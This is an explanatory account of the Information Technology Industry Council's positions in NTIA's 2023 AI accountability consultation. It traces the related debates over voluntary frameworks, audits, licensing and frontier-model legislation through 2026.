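# The Information Technology Industry Council's comments on NTIA's 2023 AI accountability request

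## What NTIA asked in April 2023, and who ITI is

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023 it asked the public how to hold the companies that build and use artificial intelligence accountable for what their systems do. It received more than 1,400 comments, including one from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies. ITI wanted accountability to be proportionate to risk and based on voluntary guidance and international standards. NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024.

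NTIA published the request on April 13 in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, under docket number NTIA-2023-0005. It was a request for comment (RFC), an agency's published invitation to answer questions. This one had 34 questions, many with sub-questions. Comments were due June 12. A pre-publication copy, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), lists June 10, but the Federal Register date is official.

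ITI and the other commenters were debating what NTIA should recommend. NTIA had no draft rule, and no general power to impose one on AI companies. In the notice, it cited its role in studying and developing policy as its authority, and promised only a report. In a press release four days after the comment deadline, NTIA (2023) described that report as a set of policy recommendations. Making any of them binding would require Congress to pass a law, or an agency with power over a particular sector, such as a banking regulator, to use its existing authority. The President could also change how federal agencies buy and use AI.

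### Assurance, audit and certification

NTIA's main subject was AI assurance, meaning reliable evidence, for people outside a company, that an AI system is "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy." Accountability also requires consequences. NTIA wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the report that came out of the request, that developers and users of AI must be able to assure others that their systems are trustworthy "and face consequences when they are not." A test report that exposes serious faults in a system provides a kind of assurance, but it doesn't create accountability if no customer, court or regulator can act on it.

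NTIA noted in its Federal Register notice that writers use "assessment" and "audit" in various ways and "without standard definition." An assessment is often a company's internal review of a system's risks or effects. An audit is often an external review at one point in time that measures performance against accepted benchmarks. But NTIA added that insiders or outsiders can do either, and can do so continuously. Independent audits range from "black box" audits, in which the auditor probes a system without the company's help, to "white box" audits, in which the company cooperates and opens up its models and processes.

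The notice does not define "certification." NTIA used the word for a nonprofit's seal of approval on an AI system, for the credentials of individual auditors, and for something a system might carry when it goes on the market. These ambiguities matter for reading any of the replies, because a company can endorse "audits" and mean reviews by its own staff.

### The questions

The table gives the questions that bear most directly on the dispute between industry and its critics.

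| Subject | Question | What NTIA wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 1, 2 | What audits, assessments and certifications are for, and whether they achieve much without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds (1e) |
| Side effects | 7 | Whether some mechanisms unduly burden innovation and the competitiveness of US developers |
| Terms | 8 | How best to define accountability, assurance, assessment and audit |
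| Supply chain | 15 | Where to focus between the first developer and the final customer |
| Risk | 17 | How to fit measures to the risk of a technology or its use, and who should calculate that risk |
| Release | 18 | Whether AI systems should come with quality assurance certifications, especially if they are higher risk |
| Barriers | 24–29 | What stands in the way of independent audits, including gaps in federal law, trade secrets, cost and the shortage of measurable standards |
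| Federal role | 30–34 | What government should require, fund or encourage, if anything, and whether rules should be uniform across sectors, states and countries |

None of the 34 questions uses the word "licensing," meaning a requirement to get approval before releasing or using a model. Questions 18 and 30 come closest, yet in its 2024 report NTIA described the RFC as having asked about "regulatory requirements such as audits or licensing." Question 18 doesn't specify who would issue a certificate or whether a company could sell a system without one, so respondents could reasonably read it as a question about either quality labels or government permission.

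NTIA cited New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and the European Union's draft AI Act, which would have required conformity assessments of some high-risk systems before deployment. It also listed ideas from academics and policy groups that it particularly wanted comment on, including mandatory audits and impact assessments, a definition of "independence" for outside auditors, procurement standards, and bounties or subsidies for good audits.

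The request also described difficulties with AI audits. A review that is too narrow can create a "false sense" of assurance. Auditors may lack access to the system, qualified auditors may be scarce, and there may be no adequate standard to audit against. In the AI supply chain, a developer that trains a tool on a customer's data may not know how the customer collected it, and the customer may use the tool in ways the developer never intended. An auditor investigating after something goes wrong has to decide whose data and whose decisions to examine.

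### The NIST framework

Another Commerce Department agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had already partly answered many of these questions. NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards, published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in January 2023. Congress had ordered the work in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The framework organizes risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

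For example, an employer might want software to rank job applicants. (NIST mentions a "hiring profile" as one possible adaptation of the framework, but this walk-through is only an illustration.) Under *govern*, the employer sets its internal rules: it keeps an inventory of its AI systems, works out which laws apply, trains its staff and makes senior executives responsible for decisions about risk. Under *map*, it writes down what the tool is for, who will use it, what outside software and data it depends on, and which applicants it might wrongly reject. That should be enough for a first decision about whether to go ahead. Under *measure*, the employer tests the tool for accuracy and bias, before use and regularly afterwards, and records any risks it cannot measure. Under *manage*, it decides whether to deploy the tool, deals with the worst risks first, monitors results, gives applicants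 a way to appeal and keeps the ability to switch the tool off. Governance continues throughout, and NIST expects users to go back and forth between the other functions.

NIST announced the framework as guidance "for voluntary use." An organization can adopt some parts and skip others, and NIST says the listed actions are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered set of steps. The framework provides for no inspection, certificate or penalty, and it does not set an acceptable level of risk. Our employer could find that its tool rejects older applicants somewhat more often than younger ones, judge the gap tolerable, and still be using the framework, though laws against age discrimination would still apply.

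The framework is far from a mandatory audit, as its treatment of outside review shows. NIST wrote that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but the corresponding item in the framework calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers "and/or independent assessors." A company can therefore satisfy it with its own employees. There was also little evidence yet that the framework worked. NIST left the evaluation of its effectiveness to future activities, and the document was three months old when NTIA sent out its questions. Supporters could cite the careful drafting and consultation behind it but could not yet show that it had prevented harm.

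### Who answered

NTIA counted roughly 1,447 written comments. According to its later breakdown, about 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organizations or people writing in an institutional capacity. Of those 175, about 48% (roughly 84) came from industry and its trade associations, 37% (roughly 65) from advocacy nonprofits, and 15% (roughly 26) from academic and other research bodies. A few elected and other government officials also commented.

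These shares measure participation and are a poor guide to the balance of opinion. SIIA (2023), the Software & Information Industry Association, has more than 450 member companies and filed a single response. Organizations outside industry also differed in what they wanted. Researchers associated with CITP (2023), Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, asked for "multiple, overlapping mechanisms" of accountability. In response to question 1e, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy nonprofit, wrote in CAIDP's *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023) that accountability practices will have no meaningful impact without clear legal standards and enforceable remedies.

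### ITI and its record with NIST

ITI was founded in 1916 and lobbies governments on behalf of technology companies. *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (Strayer, 2023), which ITI's executive vice president of policy gave to a Senate subcommittee that September, has the best description of its membership from the time of the RFC. It lists hardware, software, semiconductor, network equipment, cybersecurity, digital services and internet companies, but names none there. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) names Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel as members, but doesn't establish who belonged in 2023. Strayer also told the senators that members both develop and deploy AI, so new duties on either group would fall on companies that ITI represents.

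ITI had by then spent well over a year trying to shape the NIST framework. In its first comments, in September, ITI (2021) backed NIST's plan for a voluntary, risk-based and non-prescriptive document. To support a risk-based approach, it gave the example of one kind of image-processing algorithm that can keep a camera drone from crashing or help identify and surveil particular groups of people. Because the risk depends on how the algorithm is used, ITI argued that policy has to consider the use. It wanted NIST to provide criteria for judging how risky a use is, but not to label particular uses "high-risk" itself.

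In the same comments, ITI pointed out that NIST could draw on decades of standards when it wrote its earlier cybersecurity framework, but that AI had nothing comparable. This is a fair reason to doubt that anyone could audit AI systems consistently in 2021, and NTIA raised the same shortage two years later in question 29. Because standards can mature, the shortage is a better argument for delaying mandatory audits than for opposing them permanently. ITI proposed building on international work, and in April ITI (2022) urged NIST to align its terms and processes with standards from ISO/IEC, a joint effort of two international standards bodies. One of those standards, ISO/IEC 23894, covers AI risk management.

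In its comments on NIST's concept paper and on both 2022 drafts, ITI also asked for a separate "Respond" function for incidents. ITI reasoned that a company cannot prevent every failure, so it needs a plan for responding to them, which might include retraining a model or adjusting the metrics used to judge it. NIST preferred to keep incident response inside *manage*. In its comments on the second draft, ITI compared this to folding "Recover" into "Respond" in the cybersecurity framework, where NIST keeps the two separate. It also suggested a database of good practice from past responses. NIST kept its four functions and left incident response and recovery under *manage*.

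ITI's second set of 2022 comments also defines two roles that recur throughout the accountability debate. A developer is the entity that produces an AI system. A deployer decides the purpose and means of its use and puts it into operation, and one company can be both. ITI argued that the deployer determines much of how a general-purpose system is used, and that NIST's draft definitions overstated developers' control. This is partly right, since the maker of a general-purpose model cannot foresee every use. But a deployer usually cannot see how the developer trained or tested the model, and NIST's final text assigns shared responsibility to everyone involved.

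ITI had mixed success on other points in the final framework. In 2021 it had urged NIST to leave governance issues out of the first version, but NIST made *govern* the function that supports the other three. ITI did better on measurement. It had asked NIST to state that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that a system "poses high or infinite risk." NIST included a very similar sentence, though other commenters may have asked for the same thing, and added that being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the system's risk is low either.

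## What ITI argued in 2023

NTIA directs readers to a docket on Regulations.gov for the comments, but the text of ITI's submission was unavailable for this account. Only one point below comes from the submission. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman 2024), which NTIA published in March 2024, cites pages 4–5 of it on the readiness of companies' internal assessments and the immaturity of standards for external ones. Everything else about ITI comes from its other documents, dated June 2023 to February 2024. They are good evidence of what ITI wanted at the time, but it may have put some points differently to NTIA or left them out.

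On June 1, eleven days before NTIA's deadline, ITI answered an April letter from the two senators who led a consumer protection subcommittee. They had asked how NIST could support the use of AI, what the recipients would contribute to the case studies and tutorials planned for NIST's framework, and how to help consumers understand and trust AI products (Hickenlooper and Blackburn, 2023). Strayer later said that ITI's reply explained how its members were putting the framework into practice. In August, ITI published a guide to foundation models, which are models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Strayer testified to the senators' subcommittee in September. Courtney Lang, the vice president in charge of ITI's AI policy, submitted written testimony for a November House hearing on AI in communications (Lang, 2023). In February 2024, ITI advised NIST on its work under President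 Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, including guidelines for safe AI, the labeling of synthetic content and international standards (ITI, 2024).

Strayer covered the whole position in his testimony, so most of the argument below is his.

### Existing law before new law

Strayer told the senators, as ITI had told NIST in 2021, that policymakers should judge risks by how AI is used. He therefore argued that transparency requirements for low-risk uses would do little for users and would hold back innovation. Goodman found broad support among commenters for scaling obligations to risk, including from academics and engineers as well as companies, but commenters disagreed about which obligations should apply to high-risk uses.

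Strayer proposed that policymakers first look at how companies were adopting the NIST framework and how it could help manage risk. They would then work out which existing laws covered each harm. Congress would impose new obligations only where it found a specific harm that existing law did not address adequately. If a hiring tool discriminates against women, for instance, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already applies, and the Federal Trade Commission Act may also apply if the vendor misrepresented what the tool could do. Strayer also listed product liability for physical injuries, health privacy law, and copyright.

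This order makes sense if someone finishes the review. Strayer gave the job to the government, but he set no deadline and did not say what evidence would be enough to establish a gap. People may also be unable to use the legal rights they have. A rejected applicant, for example, may have a good claim under Title VII but never learn that software ranked her. Strayer's remedy was for companies to tell people when AI plays a significant role in a decision or interacts with them directly. That would help her find out about the tool, but not whether it was biased.

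The review could matter a great deal for copyright. Goodman reports that about 47% of individual commenters were alarmed that developers were training generative AI on copyrighted works without consent, payment or credit. Some of them wanted a new rule that would let developers train on a work only if its copyright holder opted in. Strayer treated the issue as a question for existing law, under the Copyright Act of 1976.

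Strayer identified one clear gap, the lack of a comprehensive federal privacy law, and he wanted Congress to pass one that would override state laws. More than 90% of the organizations that answered NTIA noted the importance of privacy and data protection, according to Goodman. But Strayer did not want AI rules added to a privacy bill. In 2022, ITI had objected to the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which would have required companies to evaluate the design of their algorithms and assess their impact. ITI considered those requirements premature, and so broad that they might have covered every algorithm. This was the closest ITI came to opposing compulsory assessments outright, although its objection was to the timing and scope of one bill.

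Strayer asked the government for public research into ways of testing and evaluating models, and for more technical training and education. In July 2023 ITI had also encouraged the White House to explore writing the NIST framework into federal contracts, which could make the voluntary guidance a requirement for companies that sell to the government.

Strayer wanted the government's role "limited to addressing critical risks in specific use cases." He warned that burdensome rules would drive research to other countries, and said moving was getting easier because the cost of computing for AI training was falling by an estimated 70% a year. He gave no example of a developer that had left a country because of its AI rules.

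### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

In its August guide, ITI gave developers and deployers different responsibilities. In the central passage, which Goodman quotes, ITI said that developers are best placed to assess and document a model's capabilities and limitations, while deployers are best placed to assess the risks of a particular use "when equipped with necessary information from developers."

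In the hiring example, the vendor would document how it tested the tool and what limitations it found, and the employer would consider what could go wrong in its own hiring. To do this well, the employer would need to know whether the people in the training data resembled its applicants, which only the vendor could tell it. Strayer said the deployer should be responsible for informing consumers, and asked developers to ensure their terms of sale did not forbid such disclosure.

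In its 2022 comments on NIST's draft, ITI had stressed how much of a system's use the deployer controls. Its 2023 condition about "necessary information" partly answered the objection to those comments. The condition also left developers with more to do than some commenters wanted. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on the parties deploying algorithms rather than on developers.

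ITI did not say what should happen when a developer won't share the information. Strayer said that ITI was "supportive of information-sharing" between developers and deployers, but he proposed no duty to share. He also insisted that transparency requirements should not force companies to reveal source code or sensitive intellectual property. A large employer could make disclosure a condition of buying the tool, but a small one might have to choose between buying it without the information and not buying it at all.

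Strayer's reasons for protecting source code are strongest against publishing it, which could expose trade secrets and help people manipulate a system. An auditor who examines the code under a confidentiality agreement creates a smaller risk, and Strayer did not discuss that option. Yet access largely determines what an audit can find. ARC, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told NTIA that some auditors would need as much access as someone who had stolen the model.

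### Audits without agreed criteria

In one footnote, Goodman groups ITI with the US Chamber of Commerce, the trade associations BSA and TechNet, and the software company Workday as commenters who argued that internal assessments were usable but standards for external ones were immature. She doesn't quote ITI on this. In another footnote, she gives examples of commenters who opposed audit requirements, including TechNet and the Business Roundtable but not ITI. Because the list is not exhaustive, ITI may well have opposed them too. It may also have described the immature standards without asking NTIA to rule out mandatory audits.

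Strayer made a similar point about regulation in general. Without specific standards for tasks such as measuring and evaluating models, he said, "it will not be possible to implement regulations effectively." He did not mention audits, certification or licensing in his written testimony. ITI's August guide recommended investing in better ways to measure bias and the performance of foundation models.

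BSA (2023), whose members sell software to other businesses, applied the argument to audits in comments dated June 9. It told NTIA that without common standards, the quality of audits would vary because they might "measure against different benchmarks." Suppose one auditor checks whether a hiring tool recommends men and women at similar rates, and another checks whether it predicts job performance equally well for both. The tool could pass one audit and fail the other without either auditor making a mistake. Its vendor would then have a reason to hire whichever auditor used the easier test.

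Opponents of regulation and potential auditors both saw this problem. PwC, an accounting firm that could expect to profit from AI audits, told NTIA that the word "audit" reveals little about the work done unless the auditor refers to accepted standards. The HR Policy Association, which opposed required audits in employment, said there were no mature and accepted standards for evaluating bias. The premise was therefore well supported in 2023, but there are several reasons to doubt that it justifies having no audit requirement at all.

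Some audits don't need an industry benchmark. Trail of Bits, a security company, proposed checking systems against verifiable claims instead. If a vendor advertises that its tool is equally accurate for applicants over and under 50, an auditor can test that claim. A vendor can avoid scrutiny by promising very little, but a law could specify which claims it must make.

Technical bodies cannot settle every missing criterion. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that a standard for bias audits may have to specify how much performance can vary by race or gender. More research can improve the measurement, but somebody still has to decide how much variation is acceptable. Lawmakers could act before the standards bodies agreed, as New York City had already done by requiring bias audits of some hiring tools. This alone doesn't show that the audits were useful.

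The wait for standards could also be long. Strayer pointed the senators to ISO/IEC 42001, then in preparation, which would cover the processes companies use to manage AI. ISO/IEC standards usually take about three years from proposal to publication, according to Goodman. A standard for processes would only partly fill the gap, because a company could have excellent procedures and still produce a hiring tool that discriminates.

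The lack of standards may partly result from the lack of requirements. PwC told NTIA that AI accountability suffered because no law required companies to follow specified standards, report on their systems or undergo audits. It contrasted this with financial auditing, where the federal government is involved. If companies had to buy audits, auditors and standards bodies would have more reason to agree on criteria. ITI's argument works well against a broad audit mandate in 2023 but is much weaker against a narrow one, such as checking a vendor's claims about a high-risk product.

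Cost was a separate objection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the Certification Working Group, another commenter, called audit costs modest compared with the total cost of developing a system. Both could be right, since an expense that is minor for the developer of a large model could ruin a startup. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for a voluntary, flexible and risk-based framework.

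Goodman's footnotes also show how many positions there were between purely voluntary measures and a license:

| Commenter | What it supported |
|---|---|
| Developers Alliance, an industry group | Voluntary measures, with companies assessing their own risks |
| TechNet | No mandatory independent audits for now |
| BSA | Mandatory impact assessments by developers and deployers |
| PwC | Mandatory disclosure of any outside assurance, or an explanation that no accountability work had taken place |
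| Anthropic, an AI developer | Mandatory adversarial testing before release |
| GovAI, a research organization | Mandatory outside audits of foundation models, before and after deployment |
| AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions | Mandatory audits |
| Microsoft | Licensing for foundation models |

BSA shared ITI's doubts about standards for outside audits, but it concluded that the law should require companies to assess high-risk systems themselves. It opposed making companies publish the results because it thought they would look less hard for problems if they had to. A shortage of audit criteria therefore doesn't rule out all legal duties, and an organization that wants purely voluntary accountability needs a further argument.

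### Incentives

Critics of the voluntary approach worried more about companies' incentives to undergo audits than about how to conduct them. The AFL-CIO told NTIA that "self-regulatory, self-certifying, or self-attesting" mechanisms would not protect workers and consumers well enough. It added that a certificate usually confirms only that a company followed certain guidelines, typically written by the company or its industry. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) similarly argued that the NIST framework, because it is voluntary, "does not set adequate and appropriate incentives for accountability." CAIDP suggested certification programs under federal legislation, built on established governance frameworks.

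Consumer Reports (2023) warned that even well-funded audits can fail unless they are part of an enforcement system with clear legal standards and auditors can examine the technology in depth. This supports part of ITI and BSA's argument, since audits accomplish little without criteria. But Consumer Reports wanted the law to supply the criteria, while Strayer looked mainly to international bodies in which companies do much of the drafting. The two sides agreed more about the need for standards than about who should write them or what should happen to a company that falls short.

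In his testimony for ITI, Strayer did not directly answer the AFL-CIO or CAIDP, but he argued that companies have a commercial incentive to be trustworthy. If people trust AI, he said, more of them will adopt it, and the revenue will pay for further development. He said that ITI's members were "actively adopting" the NIST framework, but he gave no figures and no example of a product that a member had changed or withheld because of it.

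The commercial incentive is real, and it probably works best where the customer bears the harm. A factory that buys poor maintenance software will notice the breakdowns and switch suppliers. A job applicant doesn't choose the software that screens her, and the employer who does may never hear about the good candidates it rejected. Even an attentive buyer needs reliable evidence to tell a trustworthy product from a well-marketed one, and outside evaluation is one way to get it. Existing law, as Strayer would point out, adds some pressure where the commercial incentive is weak, but only when somebody detects a violation.

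The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that companies may choose superficial auditors over rigorous ones. Requiring audits by law would not solve this problem if companies could still choose and pay their auditors. One academic commenter, named Farley in Goodman's footnotes, expected market incentives to favor lax audits and wanted government to strengthen auditors' independence.

### Licensing

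Microsoft's proposals went much further than Strayer's testimony. Its May 2023 policy paper, *Governing AI*, proposed a new regulator to license foundation models. As Goodman quotes it, a developer would give advance notice of large training runs, assess the model for dangerous capabilities and have internal and external experts test it before release. Microsoft's comments to NTIA proposed licensing infrastructure providers too. OpenAI also supported registration and licensing for the most capable future models, though it preferred voluntary commitments on matters such as testing before deployment.

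Licensing of this kind fits badly with ITI's principle that risk depends on use. The developer of a foundation model would need permission before anyone had decided whether to use it to screen job applicants or summarize meetings. Supporters of licensing would reply that some dangers come from what a model can do, regardless of who deploys it or for what stated purpose. SaferAI, an AI safety organization, told NTIA that some general-purpose systems could be dangerous even during training, when there is no deployer to assess the risk. Strayer did not address this argument.

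Other commenters criticized licensing on competition grounds. Engine, a startup advocacy group, said it would probably create a "regulatory moat" around large established companies. The International Center for Law & Economics worried about delays, including in correcting errors in products already on the market. Microsoft and OpenAI were well placed to afford a license, which is a reason to examine their proposals carefully. That doesn't refute their claim that the most capable models need checking before release.

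Strayer named no members in his testimony, so it does not show whether Microsoft belonged to ITI in 2023. If Microsoft was a member, a disagreement among members might explain why he left out licensing, but this is speculation. Microsoft and ITI took similar positions on federal purchasing. Microsoft wanted companies that sell critical AI systems to the government to self-attest that they were following the NIST framework, and ITI asked the White House to explore putting the framework into federal contracts.

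## What followed NTIA's report, 2024 to 2026

On the day NTIA published its report calling for the government to require independent audits of high-risk AI systems, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected that the report's emphasis on regulation "will not help the United States become a leading global adopter of AI." In the same statement, published in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she said that companies should be hiring engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers," and that voluntary frameworks adapt better to new risks. Her think tank had asked NTIA in 2023 to focus on deployers.

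Good standards would resolve ITI's complaint that standards for outside audits were immature, but Omaar would presumably object to the expense of even a well-designed audit. She assumed that audits slow adoption. Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, told reporters that trust in AI has to be informed by whether "we can hold them accountable," according to Axios. Whether audits slow adoption probably depends on the product. Few people want their spam filter audited, but a hospital may refuse to buy a diagnostic tool that hasn't been independently checked.

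ITI appears to have made no public statement on the report. It did publish its own AI Accountability Framework later in 2024.

### ITI's accountability framework

The 11-page framework lists seven "baseline" practices for developers and deployers, according to Burgan, a reporter at the government technology site MeriTalk. Under the framework, companies should assess risks early and throughout development, and test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) for vulnerabilities before release. They should also document their systems and share that information along the supply chain, tell people when they are dealing with AI, use sound training data, build in security, and appoint AI risk officers and train staff.

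ITI's position had changed slightly since 2023. Strayer had not addressed the argument that some models are dangerous whatever their eventual use, and testing before release partly addresses it. He had also been only "supportive" of developers and deployers sharing information, which ITI now called a baseline practice.

The framework also introduced "auditability," which ITI used to mean that an organization keeps documentation of its risk assessments. For example, the vendor of a hiring tool would keep the results of its bias tests. These records are useful because an investigator could later use them to find out what the vendor had known. But auditability is further from NTIA's recommendation than the word suggests, because it doesn't require anyone to inspect the records and the vendor still chooses which tests to run.

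Courtney Lang of ITI called the framework "a guide that policymakers can build on," which left room for legislation. ITI also presented the practices as ones companies already used. A law that copied them would therefore have required little more of those companies, though it could have bound others.

### Federal policy under two administrations

The Biden administration promoted testing without a new law. In August 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The White House budget office had finalized rules in March for AI used by federal agencies. The rules required testing and independent evaluation of systems that could affect people's rights or safety, though an agency's own staff could do the evaluation. The office replaced them in April 2025 but kept requirements for testing and impact assessments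 of "high-impact" AI. Neither version required an outside auditor or covered hiring tools sold only to private employers.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, in January 2025. The order had assigned NIST the work that ITI commented on in February 2024. As of June 2025, Congress had still not passed a law establishing broad authority to regulate AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

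The new administration also asked the public different questions. In 2023, NTIA asked what stood in the way of AI audits. In September 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI development and use (OSTP, 2025). This request carried out the first recommendation of the July 2025 AI Action Plan (Crowell & Moring, *White House Seeks Industry Input on Laws and Rules*, 2025).

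The Action Plan retained evaluation, calling for NIST to publish guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate their own AI systems. It also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the NIST risk framework, which ITI had relied on for much of its argument. Because a president can redirect voluntary guidance without Congress, it is quick to update but less dependable for a company planning several years ahead.

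NIST's AI Safety Institute continued with a different emphasis after the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026, the administration turned back toward testing. The CHRO Association's *Trump Administration Reverses Course Increasing Oversight of AI* attributes the change partly to the release of advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which raised fears of large-scale cyberattacks. Under a new agreement with CAISI, the government would evaluate frontier models before deployment.

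Around the beginning of June 2026, Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, ArcaMax reported. It was apparently Executive Order 14409, which also created a classified process for assessing what models can do in cyberattacks and cyberdefense, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

The reviews may have been less voluntary in practice. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria." ARI favors binding rules and had reason to stress the flaws of informal ones. If its account is right, developers faced something close to case-by-case licensing, with no published standard to meet. ITI's 2023 argument about missing criteria applies more strongly to that arrangement than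 to most of the audit proposals NTIA received. Classified assessments also give customers and the public little of the evidence that NTIA meant by AI assurance.

### The bills in Congress

The main House proposal began as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would have required frontier developers to publish how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and would have set up independent verification. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes, however, that it would not have required government approval before deployment. The draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis and had it develop voluntary standards. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's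 *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer and include independent audits and incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). All frontier developers would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time they deploy it. They could redact trade secrets, much as Strayer had wanted. Breaking the transparency and reporting rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section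 by Section* (2026).

Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce would license and oversee the "independent verification organizations" that evaluate the largest developers. Microsoft's 2023 proposal would instead have required a developer to get a license for its model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that a developer could still release a model without prior permission under the act, although the commerce secretary could suspend one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

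Several commenters told NTIA they worried that companies would shop around for lenient auditors. Licensing addresses this concern because an evaluator that could lose its license has a reason to be strict. BSA (2024) had described a precedent in finance, where Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to make sure that audits of public companies worked. Financial auditors, however, check accounts against generally accepted accounting standards. A government that licenses AI evaluators before comparable standards exist has little basis for judging their competence. Strict licensing could also leave too few evaluators, while lax licensing would give official approval to weak evaluations.

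In the Senate, the main disagreement was over who should run the tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on talks among Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that in October Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, also proposed a federal testing role.

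Government testers don't depend on developers for business, and they can use classified information about threats. But they answer to an administration that may want a model released quickly or held back for political reasons. Private evaluators are more independent of the government but depend on the developers who hire them. Using both would guard against either problem but add delay.

Advocacy groups wanted firmer commitments. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and others wrote that auditing "must be both mandatory and conducted independently" and insisted that the government, "not AI companies," set the safety standards. Consumer Reports, which signed the letter, had also answered NTIA's request in 2023.

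| Proposal in 2026 | Outside evaluation | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Independent verification organizations | No approval needed before deployment | Three-year override of laws on AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed organizations evaluate the largest developers | Emergency suspension by the commerce secretary | Override of new laws on matters including outside audits and incident reporting |
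| Senate talks, September | Who runs the tests was in dispute | Government could block a release, and the company could go to court | Override of state AI laws |
| Coalition letter, September | Mandatory and independent | Enforceable government standards, with no specific blocking power | States could go further than Congress |

These proposals brought Congress closer to requiring independent evaluation than it had been in 2023, but for different systems than NTIA had in mind. NTIA wanted audits of high-risk AI that affects rights or safety, and Davidson said the meaning of high risk would vary by sector. The FRONTIER Act covers what one sponsor, Scott Franklin, called "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models." It would usually exclude the vendor of a hiring tool, even if the tool wrongly rejected many applicants. Cantwell's principles were broader, addressing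 "catastrophic risks and other AI harms," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

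### ITI's position in 2025 and 2026

ITI's requests to the Trump administration resembled its earlier ones. For the AI Action Plan, it asked for clear, risk-based rules that would avoid unnecessary restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Leaders Tell Trump to Keep AI Regulations Light*. In October 2025, it answered OSTP's question about burdensome rules by calling for a unified federal framework (Smith 2025, *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*).

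On December 7, 2026, shortly before a new Congress began, ITI (2026) announced a federal safety framework for frontier AI, which it called a "unified regulatory approach." Strayer had wanted the government to step in only for particular uses. Frontier models are defined by capability, so ITI was now proposing to regulate a class of models as well.

This was a change in emphasis, though ITI could defend it using its earlier principles. Oxman, ITI's chief executive, had previously told senators that legislation should examine existing rules and "clearly delineate risk areas that are not adequately addressed." A model that helps its user attack a power grid could plausibly pose such a risk, since laws against the attack may do little to stop a developer from releasing the model.

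There is much weaker evidence that ITI changed its position on audits. A unified federal approach could require outside audits, or it could let developers test their own models and publish the results. ITI's 2024 framework asked companies to keep records that an auditor could use, but that is far from supporting a requirement to hire one. The call for a unified approach is also not an endorsement of licensing for models or evaluators. The word "unified" suggests that ITI wanted federal rules to replace at least some state laws, but it does not specify which ones.

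ITI and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors both wanted a single national standard, as did many companies, so this shared position is not evidence that ITI influenced the bill. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a dozen congressional aides had flown to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies. The news site Sludge published the story and listed "ITI Institute" among its subjects. The trip gave the industry access to people working on the legislation, but it doesn't establish that ITI changed any provision.

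### Have the audit standards arrived?

ISO/IEC 42001, which Strayer had pointed to while it was in preparation, was published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organization uses to govern its AI, and an outside body can certify that an organization meets them. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system may affect people and society. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organizations against 42001.

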